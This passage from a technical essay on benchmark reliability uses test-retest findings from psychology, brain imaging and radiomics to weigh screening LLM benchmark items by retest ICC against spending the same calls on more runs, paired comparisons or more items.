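The three-week gap does not explain most of the low values. When Hedge and colleagues compared scores from two parts of the same session, reliability was similarly low for most tasks. The exception was the stop-signal task, which had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.89 between odd and even trials, partly because it adjusts its difficulty to the person's recent performance.

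Low reliability increases the number of people a study needs to detect a correlation between two abilities. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study with perfectly reliable measures needs 29 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, the study needs 84. A study correlating two benchmarks would then need 84 models, which few researchers could test.

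Some psychologists have responded by improving the tasks instead of discarding them. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) describes versions of the flanker, Stroop and related tasks that encourage people to process the conflicting information. A redesigned flanker task and a combined task each measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) used data from more than 250 participants and found that reliability rose with the number of trials, but that stable scores may require more than one session.

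### Stable answers to questionnaires

The students also completed the UPPS-P, a questionnaire whose 59 questions measure five aspects of impulsivity. Its designers wanted it to distinguish between people, and the ICCs of its five scales ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the three groups.

Those values describe whole scales, and single questions can be much less reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 12 equally good questions with ICCs of only 0.25 could form a scale with an ICC of 0.80, but a cut-off of 0.4 applied to each question would reject all 12.

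The formula assumes that only the trait causes lasting differences in how people answer a question. But a person may also react to one question's wording in the same way every time, which raises that question's retest ICC without improving the measurement of the trait. In the concussion questionnaire discussed earlier, such person-by-item interactions made up two-fifths of the lasting variance attributed to people and their interactions with items. Selecting questions by retest ICC favors questions that provoke these reactions as much as questions that measure the trait. Questions of fact are the extreme case. Almost everyone would give the same answer twice when asked whether they own a motorcycle, but the answer might be a poor measure of how impulsive they are.

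Selecting questions whose answers rarely change can also make a questionnaire worse at detecting change. Hedge and colleagues point out that trait questionnaires such as the UPPS-P are meant to resist passing influences, yet some researchers use them to track people over time. This problem is smaller for benchmarks, because the model doesn't change between reruns. An item that scores steadily across reruns can still score differently between model versions, as many did for the two Qwen models.

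### Reliable brain connections predict no better

Researchers call two brain regions functionally connected when their activity rises and falls together while a person rests in a scanner. The strength of the connection is the correlation between the two regions' activity over time. Noble, Spann and colleagues (2017), in *Influences on the Test–Retest Reliability of Functional Connectivity MRI*, divided the brain into 268 regions, which gives 35,778 connections. They scanned 12 people for 36 minutes in each of four sessions, held about a week apart.

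Individual connections measured for six minutes had an average reliability of only 0.18. Scanning for 36 minutes in one session raised this to 0.39, but four six-minute scans in separate sessions reached 0.40 with a third less scanning. People's connections varied from session to session, and more minutes in the same session can't average out that variation.

Together, however, the connections identified the right person for 47 of 48 six-minute scans. Noble and colleagues matched each scan to the most similar of the other 47, three of which came from the same person, so guessing would have succeeded only 6 percent of the time. A conventional cut-off applied to the six-minute reliabilities would have rejected most of these connections.

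Noble and colleagues then tested whether the more reliable connections were more useful, using scans and intelligence-test scores from 606 other people. Their method selected the connections that correlated with intelligence, added up their strengths and used the total to predict the score of a person left out of the calculation. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.22.

A connection's reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how strongly it correlated with intelligence. This relationship is weak partly because the observed correlations are a noisy measure of each connection's usefulness. With 606 people, the correlation between intelligence and an unrelated connection has a standard deviation of 0.04 by chance.

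A more direct test removed the connections in steps of 3,200, starting with the least reliable. Prediction accuracy changed little and never improved by more than 0.025. Starting with the most reliable connections instead also made little difference. This suggests that many connections carry overlapping information, which would make it hard for any screen to show a large effect. A large benchmark in which most items measure the same ability would behave similarly.

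Connections involving larger brain regions were more reliable, probably because averaging over more tissue reduces noise. That need not have anything to do with intelligence. A benchmark item can likewise have a high ICC because of its format, for example if the format makes lucky guesses unlikely.

The study ranks individual measures by retest reliability, removes the least reliable and checks the rest against an outside standard. This makes it closer to the missing benchmark experiment than any of the item-removal studies in the previous section, although it covers only one ability and one method of prediction.

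### Discarding unstable features of medical images

In radiomics, software computes hundreds of numbers, called features, from a medical scan. These features describe the size, shape, brightness and texture of a tumor or organ, and a statistical model uses them to predict outcomes such as survival. Several expert guidelines recommend discarding features whose values change when the patient has a second scan.

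Wennmann, Rotkopf and colleagues (2024) followed this advice in *Reproducible Radiomics Features from Multi‐MRI‐Scanner Test–Retest‐Study*. They wanted to estimate, without a biopsy, the share of cancerous plasma cells in the bone marrow of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, or its precursors. In an earlier study, they had rescanned patients and computed 258 features from each scan. Seventy-five features (29 percent) had an ICC of at least 0.8 when the patient got up and had the same scan again. Only 31 (12 percent) also reached 0.8 with different scan settings and on two other scanners.

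Wennmann and colleagues trained three kinds of prediction model on 117 scans from one center, using either all 258 features or only those 31. They tested the models on 42 more scans from the same center and 143 from seven others. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual share of plasma cells.

| Prediction model | Same center, all features | Same center, 31 features | Other centers, all features | Other centers, 31 features |
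|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.44 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Support vector regression | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

At the other centers, the filter clearly improved support vector regression. The random forest did worse with it, although that difference could be due to chance. The best result with the filter (0.43) was no better than the best without it (0.44).

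The difference between the methods probably comes from how they treat unhelpful features. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which picks the features that best divide the training patients, so an uninformative feature does little harm. Two automatic selection methods also chose 31 features but ignored retest results. With those features, the random forest's correlations at the other centers were 0.42 and 0.41. Most of the features they chose described texture, and texture features were rarely reproducible across scanners. Wennmann and colleagues conclude that a feature's value depends on how much information it carries relative to its instability. This resembles the rule for weighting benchmark items by expected difference divided by noise variance.

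The strongest evidence for filtering comes from a study of esophageal cancer. In *Using high-repeatable radiomic features improves the cross-institutional generalization of prognostic model*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) split 5,970 features at the median ICC of 0.535 and built separate prediction models from each half. They scored each model by the chance that it correctly predicts which of two patients will do better. On the 792 patients from the training hospital, the high-ICC and low-ICC models did about equally well. On 120 patients from a second hospital, the high-ICC models scored 0.67 for recurrence and 0.63 for survival, compared with 0.61 and 0.56 for the low-ICC models.

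Both halves offered the same number of features, so the smaller size of a filtered set can't explain the result. The comparison shows that unstable features work less well at a new hospital, but it did not include a model built from all the features, so it doesn't show whether removing the unstable ones improves such a model. The ICCs also came from simulated changes, in which software rotated the image and redrew the tumor's outline, rather than from real second scans.

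The high-ICC features duplicated one another more than the low-ICC features did. After Gong and colleagues removed features that largely duplicated others, only 182 of the 2,985 high-ICC features remained, compared with 435 of the low-ICC ones. They had already set aside 540 features that mostly reflected the tumor's volume, and these had a median ICC of 0.89. Selecting by ICC alone would therefore have favored many versions of one easily measured quantity. A benchmark screen could likewise favor many items that test the same skill if scores on that skill are steadier across reruns than scores on the others.

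In *Establishment of a CT-based radiomic feature robustness databank for OPC patients*, Wang, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2025) also found that filtering improved predictions for throat cancer patients at two other institutions. Of 1,395 features, 470 had an average ICC above 0.9 under simulated changes. The ICCs and the prediction models used data from the same collection of patients, which the researchers acknowledge may make the test circular.

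They also measured the gap between a model's accuracy on its training patients and its accuracy on new ones. The gap was smallest with a cut-off of 0.5, the lowest they tried. But a smaller gap is not always an improvement. In the myeloma study, filtering narrowed the random forest's gap mainly because the model performed much worse at the original center.

*CT-based radiomics in predicting the efficacy of preoperative neoadjuvant chemoimmunotherapy* (2026), a meta-analysis of lung cancer research, suggests that skipping the ICC filter may reduce accuracy. Studies that skip the filter may also be weaker in other ways, so this evidence is less informative than a comparison with and without the filter on the same patients.

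### A stable list may not carry over

Which features pass a filter depends heavily on how researchers repeat the scan. In *Test–Retest Data for Radiomics Feature Stability Analysis*, van Timmeren, Leijenaar and colleagues (2016) computed the same 542 features in two groups of patients. They used the concordance correlation, which resembles an ICC that counts systematic shifts as error, with a cut-off of 0.85. In 27 lung cancer patients scanned twice within 15 minutes, 234 features passed. In 40 rectal cancer patients scanned 5 to 19 days apart, nine passed, eight of which had also passed in the lung group.

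Nearly all the features that passed the harder test had therefore also passed the easier one, but passing the easier test was a poor predictor of passing the harder one. The rankings were somewhat more consistent between the groups than the cut-off results. Of the 100 most stable features in each group, 36 were the same, twice as many as expected by chance.

Scan settings, slice thickness and the type of cancer also differed between the groups, so the longer interval may not be the main cause. The tumors may also have changed within days, in which case the filter would discard features that had correctly detected the change. *¹⁹F MRI radiomic features* (2026) rules out such changes by scanning a phantom, a test object whose contents stay the same. The share of stable features still fell from 48.9 percent within a session to 24.9 percent between sessions, so the scanning process alone can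 cause a large drop.

Image processing also affects how many features count as stable. For *In vivo variability of MRI radiomics features in prostate lesions*, Zhang, Neelsen and colleagues (2025) rescanned 43 men after a break of a minute or two outside the scanner. In one type of image, between 39 and 52 of 107 features counted as stable, depending on how the software adjusted the brightness of the same scans. A benchmark designer who changes the grader or the prompt may similarly need to recalculate every item's ICC.

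There is no agreed ICC cut-off. *Radiomics Models for Predicting Microvascular Invasion in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review of liver cancer research, found that fewer than half of the studies calculated an ICC, and that the cut-offs varied between 0.75, 0.80 and 0.9.

### Rerunning a model is easier than retesting a person

People remember test questions and get tired. Psychologists reduce these effects by leaving days or weeks between sessions, but the person may change in the meantime. A model that starts each run afresh has neither problem, so variation between its reruns measures noise more purely than variation between a person's sessions does.

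An evaluator can also keep an unreliable item and average its scores over several runs instead of discarding it. Radiologists usually have only one scan of a new patient, and a second CT scan means more radiation, so they may have little choice but to drop a feature that is unstable in a single scan.

Part of the benefit of filtering in radiomics may not transfer to benchmarks. A radiomics model must learn weights for hundreds of features from perhaps a hundred patients, so it can easily fit chance patterns. Filtering reduces that risk by removing features. An ordinary benchmark score weights every item equally and learns nothing from the data, so it does not carry this risk.

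Errors also combine differently in scans and benchmarks. If a patient moves during a scan, hundreds of features may change together, and adding more features won't cancel the error. A model's errors on separate items are mostly independent, except when something like an overloaded server affects the whole run. A total over many noisy benchmark items can therefore be more reliable than a total over equally noisy features from one scan.

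Benchmark designers are at a disadvantage in having few models to calibrate with. When Wang, Zwanenburg and colleagues recalculated their ICCs with different numbers of patients, the averages for the six features whose values varied most stabilized only at about 200 patients.

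## A screening procedure and its cost against more runs

An item may have a low ICC because it is faulty, because models are inconsistent on it, or because the panel models are too alike for the item to separate them. The procedure below therefore uses reruns only to help decide which items people inspect. An item leaves the benchmark only if an inspector finds a fault and can't repair it. The example uses 1,000 items and a panel of ten models.

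```
choose 10 models close in ability to those the benchmark will compare
run each model 10 times on every item under fixed settings
save all answers, marks and error logs
set 5 of the models aside for the test

for each item, from runs 1-5 of the other 5 models:
    within  = average variance of a model's repeated scores
    between = variance of the model averages - within / 5
    shrink both estimates towards the average item
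    flag the item if within is high and the models don't detectably differ
    flag it also if the weaker models reliably do better
check on runs 6-10 whether flagged items show the same pattern

mix flagged items with some unflagged ones
inspect the answer key, wording, grader and timeouts of each
    faulty: repair the item, or remove it if repair fails
    sound:  keep it

test the screened set on the 5 models set aside
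if it passes: freeze it, run the new models, report full and screened scores
```

### Choosing and running the panel

The panel needs models about as strong as the ones people will later compare. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes a test in which researchers chose items using only the weakest 50 or 70 percent of models, then scored the strongest 30 percent. A random subset of items beat every selection method except one, which it roughly matched. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts a new model's performance from a set of reference models, and removing the stronger reference models hurt the predictions much more than removing the weaker ones.

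Screening runs should use the same settings as the later comparisons, including the interface. According to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the thinking version of GPT 5.4 had a test–retest reliability of 95.9 percent on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, through the programming interface and 77.5 percent in the chatbot. An item could therefore pass a screen in one setting and fail it in the other.

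Each run should also start in a fresh session. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that providers may return stored answers, as happened to Anand, or update a model without notice. An update during calibration makes the noise look larger than it is.

### Finding items to inspect

The designer never uses the five reserved models to choose items, so all ten of their runs are available for the test. For the other five models, the later runs show whether an item flagged in the earlier ones was noisy by chance.

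With pass/fail scores, an item has high noise and shows no difference between models when they all pass it at about the same rate, well away from 0 and 100 percent. Many sound items look like this in a small sample. With five models and five runs each, an F-test at the 5 percent level would miss the difference between models on about 78 percent of items with a true ICC of 0.14, like the medium-difficulty item in the earlier example of three models on an S-shaped curve. With ten models and ten runs each, it would still miss the difference on about a third.

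Shrinkage and the subtraction of run noise work as described earlier, and the subtraction can matter a great deal. Wang drew five answers per question from two models on the maths benchmark MATH500 and estimated how much the true difference between the models varied from question to question. Without the subtraction, the estimate was typically off by 70 percent, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

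The second flag is for wrong answer keys, which reruns don't reveal. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such errors in the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They fitted two curves to each item, one assuming that very strong models' answers match the key and the other assuming that they never do. They then ranked items by how much better the second curve fitted. Of the top 200 items, 95 percent had wrong labels, judging by reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' assessments.

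Simply ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key reached 91.5 percent. Neither method needs reruns, so neither needs new model calls where item-level results are already public. The first method can't rank items on which all models give the same answer, so the designer should separately inspect those that every strong model fails.

Continuous scores, such as partial credit, use the same variance formulas. The designer first puts all items on a common scale, because an item marked out of 100 would otherwise dominate one marked out of 5. The pass rate no longer determines the noise, and a single disastrous run can make an item look very noisy. A few extreme scores had this effect in the agent experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, so it helps to look at the individual runs before flagging an item.

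### Inspecting and repairing

Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found that many of the wrong labels came from mechanical rules, such as a format checker that approved a response for its layout. Others were errors copied from older benchmarks, and some items had no single best answer. Hu and colleagues found wrong keys, duplicate options and a question that didn't identify its subject clearly among the items they had flagged. One flagged MATH item led them to a bug in their own code for extracting reference answers.

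Screening should include checking the logs for timeouts. In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, 7.3 percent of runs exceeded the time limit, and identical code can pass on one submission and time out on another. An item with inconsistent timeouts needs a longer limit or a steadier server and should not be deleted, because the problem itself is sound.

Inspectors shouldn't know which items the statistics flagged, because people who expect a fault are more likely to find one. The fault rate among unflagged items also serves as a baseline. By the GPT-5.4 labels, 81 percent of the items Land and Bikel flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the rest. If the two rates are similar in a new benchmark, the flags aren't helping to find faulty items.

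If the answer key or the grader is wrong, the designer can regrade the saved answers. Changing the wording or the time limit requires new runs, which would take 3,000 calls for 30 items with this panel.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method that saves calls by discarding items on which models show almost no variation. But steady items can stay, because an item that looks steady may still expose a rare failure, like the dangerous request discussed earlier.

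### The test a screen must pass

On the reserved models, the screened set should beat both a random subset of the same size and the full set given the same number of calls. The first comparison needs many random subsets, because a single one may be lucky. If the screen removes 100 of 1,000 items, the second comparison is between eleven runs of the remaining 900 (9,900 calls) and ten runs of the full set (10,000 calls).

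The measure is how often each option ranks the better of two models first. A larger z-score isn't enough, because a subset that reliably scores the worse model higher also produces one. The designer needs an independent reference, like the kind described earlier, to determine which model is better.

Five reserved models form only ten pairs, so one pair switching order moves the result by ten percentage points. Repeating the procedure with different models set aside gives more pairs, but the results overlap and aren't independent. A designer may well be unable to show that the screen helps. Correcting a wrong answer key is still justified, whatever the effect on the ranking.

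In the closest existing test, Hu and colleagues selected 100 items from each of six benchmarks, favoring items on which the pass rate rises sharply from weaker to stronger models and stronger models answer consistently. In one version, they chose the items using Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models and tested them on six Qwen3 models. They then added up the gaps between neighboring models that were in the expected direction. The total was 1.04 to 3.28 times the full benchmark's, compared with 0.96 to 1.12 times for random subsets.

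So the choice of items carried over to other models to some extent. But on MATH, the Kendall correlation with the full benchmark's ranking was only 0.72, compared with 1.00 for items chosen using Qwen3 itself. Wider gaps also help only if the noise doesn't grow with them, and this measure doesn't account for noise.

### What the calibration calls would otherwise buy

Screening 1,000 items with ten runs of each of ten models takes 100,000 calls. The same number of calls would cover 50 full runs of each of two new models. If each model's within variance is 0.05 per item, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard error of 1.0 point. With 50 runs each, the standard error falls to 0.14 points, and a true lead of 0.4 points would be significant about 80 percent of the time. For one comparison on a fixed set of sound items, the extra runs are clearly the better use of the calls,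 because screening uses them all before either new model has been run.

Screening can repay its cost if many models later use the benchmark. Suppose a share q of the items are coin flips, as noisy as the rest, and the screen removes exactly those. Each run is then shorter by the share q, and the evaluator also needs fewer runs, by the same share, to reach the same z-score. So

calls needed after screening = (1 − q)² × calls needed before

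The table assumes that an evaluator would otherwise run each new model ten times on the full set, which takes 10,000 calls.

| Coin-flip items | Calls saved per new model | New models needed to repay 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 975 | 103 |
| 10% | 1,900 | 53 |
| 20% | 3,600 | 28 |
| 50% | 7,500 | 14 |

The last row has the same share of coin flips as the earlier 200-item example, where dropping them cut the attempts needed to a quarter. A real screen would miss some coin flips, so evaluators would have to test more models before it saved as many attempts as it used. If they run each model only once, they would need roughly ten times as many models. Inspecting 200 items at 15 minutes each would also take about 50 hours of staff time.

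However, the calibration runs aren't wasted if the designer wants scores for the panel models anyway. A popular public benchmark may test hundreds of models, and a developer may run the same benchmark on every checkpoint of a model in training. Repairing items can also be worthwhile for a single comparison, because reruns can't correct a wrong answer key.

A small pilot can show whether a full calibration is worthwhile. If it shows little noise, a screen would have little to remove. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs for the pilot. In their data, a pilot of that size on half the problems predicted the across-items ICC on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 using all five runs. Two runs of the ten-model panel would take 20,000 calls.

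### What averaging and pairing gain

Wang splits the variance of a single answer's score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance is the within-item variance, and data variance comes from the choice of items. For one model, data variance is the between-item variance of its pass rates. For the difference between two models, it is the between-item variance of the difference in their pass rates. This is usually much smaller because similar models do poorly on the same items.

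This explains why repeated runs can seem nearly useless in one study and very valuable in another. Suppose two models each have a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.05, and their pass rates correlate at 0.95 across items. For one model's score, going from one run per item to unlimited runs reduces the variance per item from 0.20 to 0.15, which narrows the confidence interval by 13 percent. For the difference between the models, the between-item variance is 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.015 and the within-item variance is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Unlimited runs reduce the total from 0.115 to 0.015, which narrows the interval by 64 percent.

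To get this benefit, the evaluator has to use a paired comparison, subtracting the two models' scores item by item, instead of computing a separate error bar for each model. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models near 50 percent accuracy.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
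| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing requires no extra calls and helps as much here as averaging does. Adding averaging to a paired comparison reduces the smallest significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Without averaging, the same improvement would take 4 to 16 times as many questions. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part, so enough averaging would more than halve the total.

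An evaluator who has rerun a benchmark should estimate the noise from the results on individual items rather than from the few total scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 coin-flip questions with five runs, the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance of the one based on items.

### More items or more runs

With n items and T runs of each, the earlier formula for a score on items sampled from a larger pool becomes

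variance of the score = between variance / n + within variance / (n × T)

With a fixed budget of n × T calls, the second term is the same however the evaluator splits the calls between items and reruns. The first term shrinks as n grows, so the best plan is to run as many different items as possible once each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 calls and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance, in which running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 items 40 times each.

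Messing (2026) confirmed this on MMLU in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the calls on new items first and, once those ran out, on new prompt wordings.

The advice assumes that new items are free. If writing and checking an item costs as much as c calls, the best number of runs according to Zhou and colleagues is

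best number of runs = √(c × within variance / between variance)

In their data, within-item variance was about 0.28 times between-item variance, so repeating runs becomes worthwhile when an item costs more than about 3.5 calls. Five runs are best when an item costs about 88 calls. Even if an item costs ten times that, using five runs widens the interval by only 1.3 percent compared with the best number of runs.

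The formula describes how well a score generalizes to new items. If the question is only whether a score on these items would repeat, the between-item term needs another factor, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows:

variance around the full-benchmark score = (1 − n / N) × between variance / n + within variance / (n × T)

N is the number of items in the benchmark. When the evaluator runs all of them, the first term is zero and only run noise remains. With 1,000 items, a between variance of 0.15 and a within variance of 0.05, one full run has a standard error of 0.7 points for these items. Unlimited runs would reduce that to zero, but the standard error for new items would still be 1.2 points.

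NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Screening can make the fixed score more repeatable but worsen generalization, because it leaves fewer items and those items may be unrepresentative.

An evaluator interested only in the fixed items can measure the score's precision by repeating some of them. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, point out that one run per task may give exactly the right score, but the evaluator can't know that without some repeats. They planned five runs of each of 880 coding tasks and estimated the average score over all 4,400 runs from 1,100 of them. These were one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks chosen at random. Their confidence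 intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6 percent.

Adding runs is poor value when most of the error comes from other sources. In a safety benchmark that Messing examined, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. Using three judges and three prompts without repeats lowered the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the original cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

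### When measured reliability supports a comparison

A designer may want to know whether a noisy item would discriminate well if the noise were gone. The textbook correction divides the item's observed discrimination by the square root of the two reliabilities:

corrected discrimination = observed discrimination / √(item's across-models ICC × ICC of the rest)

If an estimated ICC is close to zero by chance, the corrected correlation becomes very large. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied the same correction to two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn, each averaged over two training seeds. The corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1 in 70 of 100 image classes. They also proved that the correction's mean squared error is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate seeds.

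Li and Ni's method corrects a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by their upper confidence limits instead of the estimates. In simulations with 500 units, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 units and low reliability, it made no correction 87 percent of the time. For a benchmark item, the units are models, and the panel has ten. At the 10 percent significance level Li and Ni use, an item's estimated ICC would have to exceed about 0.07 for the correction to apply, while items that help separate two similar models may have a true ICC of 0.01. The correction will therefore rarely be available for the items a designer is most unsure about.

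Reliable scores in one setting also don't show which model is better in another. Li and Ni tested 15 models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with 16 combinations of wording and answer order. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without worked examples in the prompt, but trailed it by 16.6 points with two examples. Both gaps were clearly larger than the uncertainty. Across four benchmarks, 16 of 270 pairs of models reversed order in this way, and averaging the two settings produced a single winner for 15 of them.

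Li and Ni name a winner only when the confidence intervals, widened to allow for all the comparisons, favor the same model in every setting. This gave a winner for 221 pairs and no verdict for 33. The rule has less power than averaging the settings. In simulations where the true ranking was the same in both settings, it found the right winner for 89.5 percent of pairs, while averaging found nearly all.

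The same rule would work for a screened benchmark, with the full and screened sets as the two settings. Agreement between them is weak evidence, since they share most of their items. But if one model clearly does better on the full set and another on the screened set, the ranking depends on the removed or repaired items, and readers need to see those items before accepting either result.

### When to repeat the screen

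Repairs to an answer key last, but noise estimates go out of date as models improve. Recalibrating is reasonable when new models score clearly above the strongest panel model, when many items reach a pass rate near 100 percent, or when the prompt, grader, tools or interface changes.

The designer can recalibrate with 10,000 calls instead of another 100,000 by replacing only the weakest panel model. The designer runs the new model ten times, then recomputes the flags from those runs and the other models' saved results. Inspectors then need to look only at newly flagged items. To keep scores comparable, the designer should give each frozen set a version number and rescore older models from their saved answers, running them only on reworded items they never attempted.

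Another option is to choose items separately for each model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a method that estimates a model's ability as the test proceeds and picks items of suitable difficulty. Its scores varied less than those from random items, and the advantage was much larger with 10 items than with 500. The method avoids a fixed set of items that suits only one generation of models, but it still relies on item difficulties estimated from earlier models. Two models may also answer few of the same items, which loses much of the benefit of a paired comparison.
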